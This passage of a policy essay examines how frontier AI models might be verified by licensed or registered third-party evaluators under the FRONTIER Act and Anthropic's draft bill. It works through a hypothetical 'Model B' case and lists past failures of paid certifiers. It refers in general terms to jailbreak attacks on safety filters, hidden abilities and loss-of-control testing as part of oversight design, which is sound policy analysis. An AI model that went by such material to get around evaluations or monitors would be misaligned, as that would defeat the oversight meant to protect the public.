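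That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing. An applicant submits a plan covering its tests, methods and staff. The Under Secretary can license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence on any of six findings. One is that the verifier's methods have become obsolete. Another is that models it verified lacked acceptable protection against catastrophe, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to record the problems they find, but it may also lead a nervous verifier to list so many that readers cannot tell which are serious.

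Under the bill, a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years needs a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. A competent third party can do the audit without a licence. Only developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate. A clean yearly audit therefore can't replace the verifier's assessment.

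Trahan's office argues that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model, adds that competing verifiers will improve their methods and that the threat of losing a licence will keep them honest.

The weak point is that the developer still chooses its verifier. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. The best evidence that this matters is *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013), a study of 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Auditors under the normal arrangement often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was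 higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Assigning auditors would be harder in AI, where there may be only three or four qualified teams.

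Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Revocation would therefore be the main penalty for careless work, but an official might hesitate to revoke a licence if that left developers with no verifier to hire.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes Anthropic's lighter alternative, a draft bill that became public in October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department instead of earning a licence, and companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

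A register is quick to set up and avoids the shortage of approved assessors that stalled the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme. It also gives less power to officials who might abuse it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the leaked draft almost entirely lacks the FRONTIER Act's rulemaking powers. He grants that this might make sense to someone who distrusts the executive branch, and he prefers the draft's terms on auditors' access and continuous employment. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft puts the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The authority would learn from a register who an evaluator is, but very little about whether its work is good.

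Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer of auditors, and American finance has had one since 2002. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and read their files. The board's staff estimated that in about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Still, these were registered, experienced firms, and anyone reading only their published opinions would have missed the problem.

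This is the best argument for an overseer, since licensing mostly involves checking an auditor before it starts work. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary see a verifier's supporting material and order a new assessment to reproduce its findings, but it wouldn't require either routinely. An authority could do much the same without a new law. Before relying on Model B's audit, it could read the auditors' working files and rerun a sample of their tests.

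| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of evaluators | Licence from CAISI | Licence from an Under Secretary of Commerce | Registration with the Commerce Department |
| Frequency of reviews | Twice a year | At least every six months | Periodic |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | No agency has a veto over release | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
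| Position in early December 2026 | Split into separate bills | Under revision | Private draft, with changes promised |

None of the three is close to becoming law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) adds that the revision would preserve stricter state laws, but that Trahan has released only a summary. The current version lapses in January, when this Congress ends. Two speakers Keith heard on December 1 did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year.

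Even if Congress passed the bill now, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. That deadline could easily fall in mid-2028 or later.

Anthropic has said it will revise its draft AI safety bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wants the new wording to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The overseer described by Brundage and colleagues is still only a proposal.

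### Deciding the case of Model B

The authority compares coverage first. The audit matches the full evaluation on one of eight claims, that published jailbreaks don't get past the filters, so the authority accepts that finding and doesn't ask anyone to repeat the work. The audit gives weaker evidence on three claims and none on the other four.

Next it checks whether passing the audit predicts passing the full evaluation, which could support only the three weaker claims. The developer has no record of similar audits run alongside full evaluations. Even such a record wouldn't make the hacking and biology results usable, because the auditors tested a version that refuses dangerous requests. The two days of expert attacks on the filters also amount to only two or three independent trials.

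Model A's evaluation helps a little, because the two models score the same on biology questions and the company protects both sets of weights under the same rules. But Model B is better at hacking and works unattended for days, which Model A never did.

The period of validity hardly matters, because the jailbreak finding can remain valid for as long as the developer's weekly tests keep confirming it, and the authority has accepted nothing else that needs an end date. The authority therefore refuses to treat the audit as equivalent in any of the four risk areas.

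| Risk area | Equivalent? | What the developer can still use | What must happen before provisional approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | No | The finding on published jailbreaks | Hacking tests on a version that does not refuse |
| Biological | No | The same finding, and perhaps Model A's uplift study | Biology tests on a version that does not refuse, and a new uplift study if the old one doesn't carry over |
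| Loss of control | No | Nothing | An end to long unattended work |
| Information security | No | Part of the finding that staff follow the rules | A check on who can reach the weights, and attempts to steal them |

The developer also has to prove that the auditors tested the model that is going on sale. The uplift study could cause the longest delay. If Model A's study doesn't carry over, the developer needs a new one, and in the study by Hong and colleagues the laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. Waiting is probably right, because one user could be enough to cause the harm and nobody could reverse it.

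The refusal letter should include this table. The developer asked only for equivalence, so the authority should explain that the developer could also ask for provisional approval. With that approval, the developer could sell Model B to vetted customers for six months if the checks go well and a qualified team has started the full evaluation.

### Changing one fact at a time

In each column of the next table, one fact about the case is different and everything else stays the same.

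| Risk area | Auditors had deep access to the model | Model B differs only slightly from Model A | Someone reliably monitors changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Hacking result may count, filter attacks still too brief | Still refused | Still refused |
| Biological | May count, if Model A's uplift study carries over | May count, with recent evidence | Still refused |
| Loss of control | Still refused | May count, after tests of the model's tendencies | Still refused |
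| Information security | Still refused | May count, after a check on the rules | Still refused |

With deep access, the auditors could have used a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Their hacking tests would then be a shorter form of the full evaluation's tests, and the authority could check whether the shorter form understates the model's score by more than a margin set in advance. Their attacks on the filters would still be too brief, because such attacks depend more on weeks of expert work than on access. Access to the internals would give the auditors some evidence about hidden abilities, but probably not enough to settle the question. To check whether staff would stop a misbehaving agent or protect the weights, the auditors would need access to the company as well as the model.

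Now suppose the extra training was brief, the two models score the same on hard tests, and Model B does no long unattended work. Most of Model A's evaluation could then carry over to Model B, but not the hacking result, because Model A's higher score on the retest has put its original pass in doubt.

Model A passed nine months ago, so its result may also be out of date. If a change large enough to undo a result happens every four months on average, there is only about a 10% chance that none has happened since. If someone had been catching nine in ten of those changes, the chance that none had been missed would be about 80%. Without that monitoring, the authority would have to recheck much of what it hoped to reuse.

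Monitoring makes provisional approval less dangerous because it lets the authority learn early that something has changed. It doesn't change a verdict on its own, because it can't reveal what the tests missed.

With all three changes, the main work left would be the long expert attacks on the filters, the retest of Model A's hacking result, and the question of hidden abilities. The developer could probably finish this much smaller evaluation before release.

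### What the record should contain

The FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders that suspend a dangerous model are a useful template for approvals. Such an order must identify the developer and the model, describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity", set out the restrictions and a timetable, and state the criteria for lifting it. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must also describe how. An approval needs the same parts, plus an account of what the authority decided not to require.

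Suppose Model B's developer applies for provisional approval and passes the early checks. The record might read as follows.

| Part | Entry for Model B |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Sale of one dated version to at most 300 vetted organisations while evaluators finish the full evaluation; not valid for any other model or law |
| Standard applied | Each claim needs the confidence that the full evaluation would give; claims that fall short are listed as gaps |
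| Gaps accepted, and why | Long expert attacks on the filters, because customers are vetted; staff response to misbehaving agents, because the model does no long unattended work; hidden abilities, because even the full evaluation may not settle them |
| Conditions | No publication of weights; a log of all changes; monthly reports from the developer and directly from the evaluators |
| End date | Six months after approval, without any further decision |
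| Withdrawal triggers | Theft of the weights; a failed test; a breach of a condition; an unlogged change; loss of Model A's pass, if the biology finding depends on it |
| Published reasons | This table, the names of the officials who decided, and an explanation of anything withheld |

The entry on gaps is the most useful part of the record, though officials will be tempted to keep it vague. Each reason in it depends on a condition or fact that someone can check. If the developer later wants to sell to the public, anyone can see that vetting was the reason for postponing the filter attacks, and that those attacks must now be done before the sale. If the record only called the remaining risk "acceptable", the next official would have no reasons to check.

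The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could apply that test only by estimating both, and a very useful model could pass it while being quite dangerous. An authority that uses such a standard should record its estimates of both.

The bill lets a developer redact the published version of an assessment to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must describe each redaction's character and justify it in that version. An authority could follow the same rule. For example, it should withhold the details of a successful attack on the filters, but it has no good reason to hide that the attack succeeded.

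### Withdrawing approval

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that concludes that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid has seven days to tell the government and the developer. The developer then has 21 days to send the government its response and the verifier's opinion of that response. The process can take four weeks, and the model can stay on sale throughout unless the government finds an *imminent* catastrophic risk. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps before a risk becomes imminent. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's order even when the risk is imminent.

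Model B's authority can act sooner because its law makes approval a condition of sale. A trigger should suspend the approval at once, and the developer can then argue for getting it back. The developer should bear the burden of proof because it asked for an exception. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary must justify an emergency order at a hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That is fair when the government is stopping something that was otherwise lawful.

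A suspension also has to reach the right models. An emergency order under the bill covers any model made by modifying the weights of the one it names, unless the order provides otherwise. Without such a rule, the developer could fine-tune Model B for an afternoon and sell the result under a new name. Decisions that rely on the withdrawn one need reviewing as well, so the authority should keep a list of them. (Illinois's law has no provision for developers that rely on a federal rule after it stops qualifying.)

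The developer's customers need to know in advance how withdrawal would work. A hospital that uses Model B to find flaws in its software shouldn't first learn about the suspension when the model stops responding. If the contract includes the end date and the triggers for withdrawal, the hospital can keep an alternative ready.

### How the arrangement goes wrong

**Shopping for a lenient certifier.** In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same kind of design faults as the hip DePuy had recalled two years earlier. They presented it to several of the private bodies that could approve devices for the whole European market, and found one willing to accept the design. A manufacturer needed approval from only one body, so stricter bodies could not protect patients from a device that a lenient one approved.

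In AI, signs of shopping for a lenient evaluator would be a developer that changes evaluators shortly after seeing draft results, or an evaluator that keeps gaining business and never reports a failure. American listed companies have to disclose when they change auditors and whether they disagreed with the former auditor. An authority could ask each applicant to list every evaluator it approached in the past two years and to provide any unfinished reports.

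**Routine renewal.** TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display and told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

Renewal can also be empty even when the checks take place. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the French breast-implant maker PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and did not inspect its business records or the implants. PIP was filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone, which French inspectors uncovered in 2010. An authority should therefore worry if a renewal contains no new test results, or if every round repeats the same tests on dates the company knew beforehand. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act lapse after at most 90 days, and the Commerce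 Secretary can renew one only on a fresh finding. The same rule would be a good one for approvals.

**A lower tier becoming the norm.** In 1976 Congress let some older types of high-risk medical device keep using the easier 510(k) route until the FDA decided how to treat them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the FDA still hadn't finished deciding. The FDA had cleared 228 high-risk devices through that route in the five years to 2007, though nobody had decided that these devices deserved lighter review.

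An authority can detect a drift away from full evaluations by publishing, each year, how many models took the full evaluation and how many took something less. If the second number keeps growing, the authority should look at the recorded reasons. A run of exceptions for the same reason means the authority has changed the rule without saying so, and it should either defend the change in public or stop granting the exceptions. Evaluators who no longer run full evaluations will also forget how, and then the authority can't check whether the lighter ones still predict anything.

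A company can advertise partial recognition as full. In July 2015 the FDA cleared one herpes virus test from the blood-testing start-up Theranos. The company announced the decision as a validation of its finger-prick technology in general, although it was selling more than 200 tests. The following year Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines.

An announcement that names the authority but leaves out the scope of its approval is a warning sign. Under FDA rules, suggesting that clearance amounts to official approval is misbranding. An AI authority could similarly write the claim that developers may make and treat any broader claim as a breach of the approval's conditions. As things stand, Model B's developer could accurately advertise only that the authority accepted its auditors' finding on published jailbreaks.
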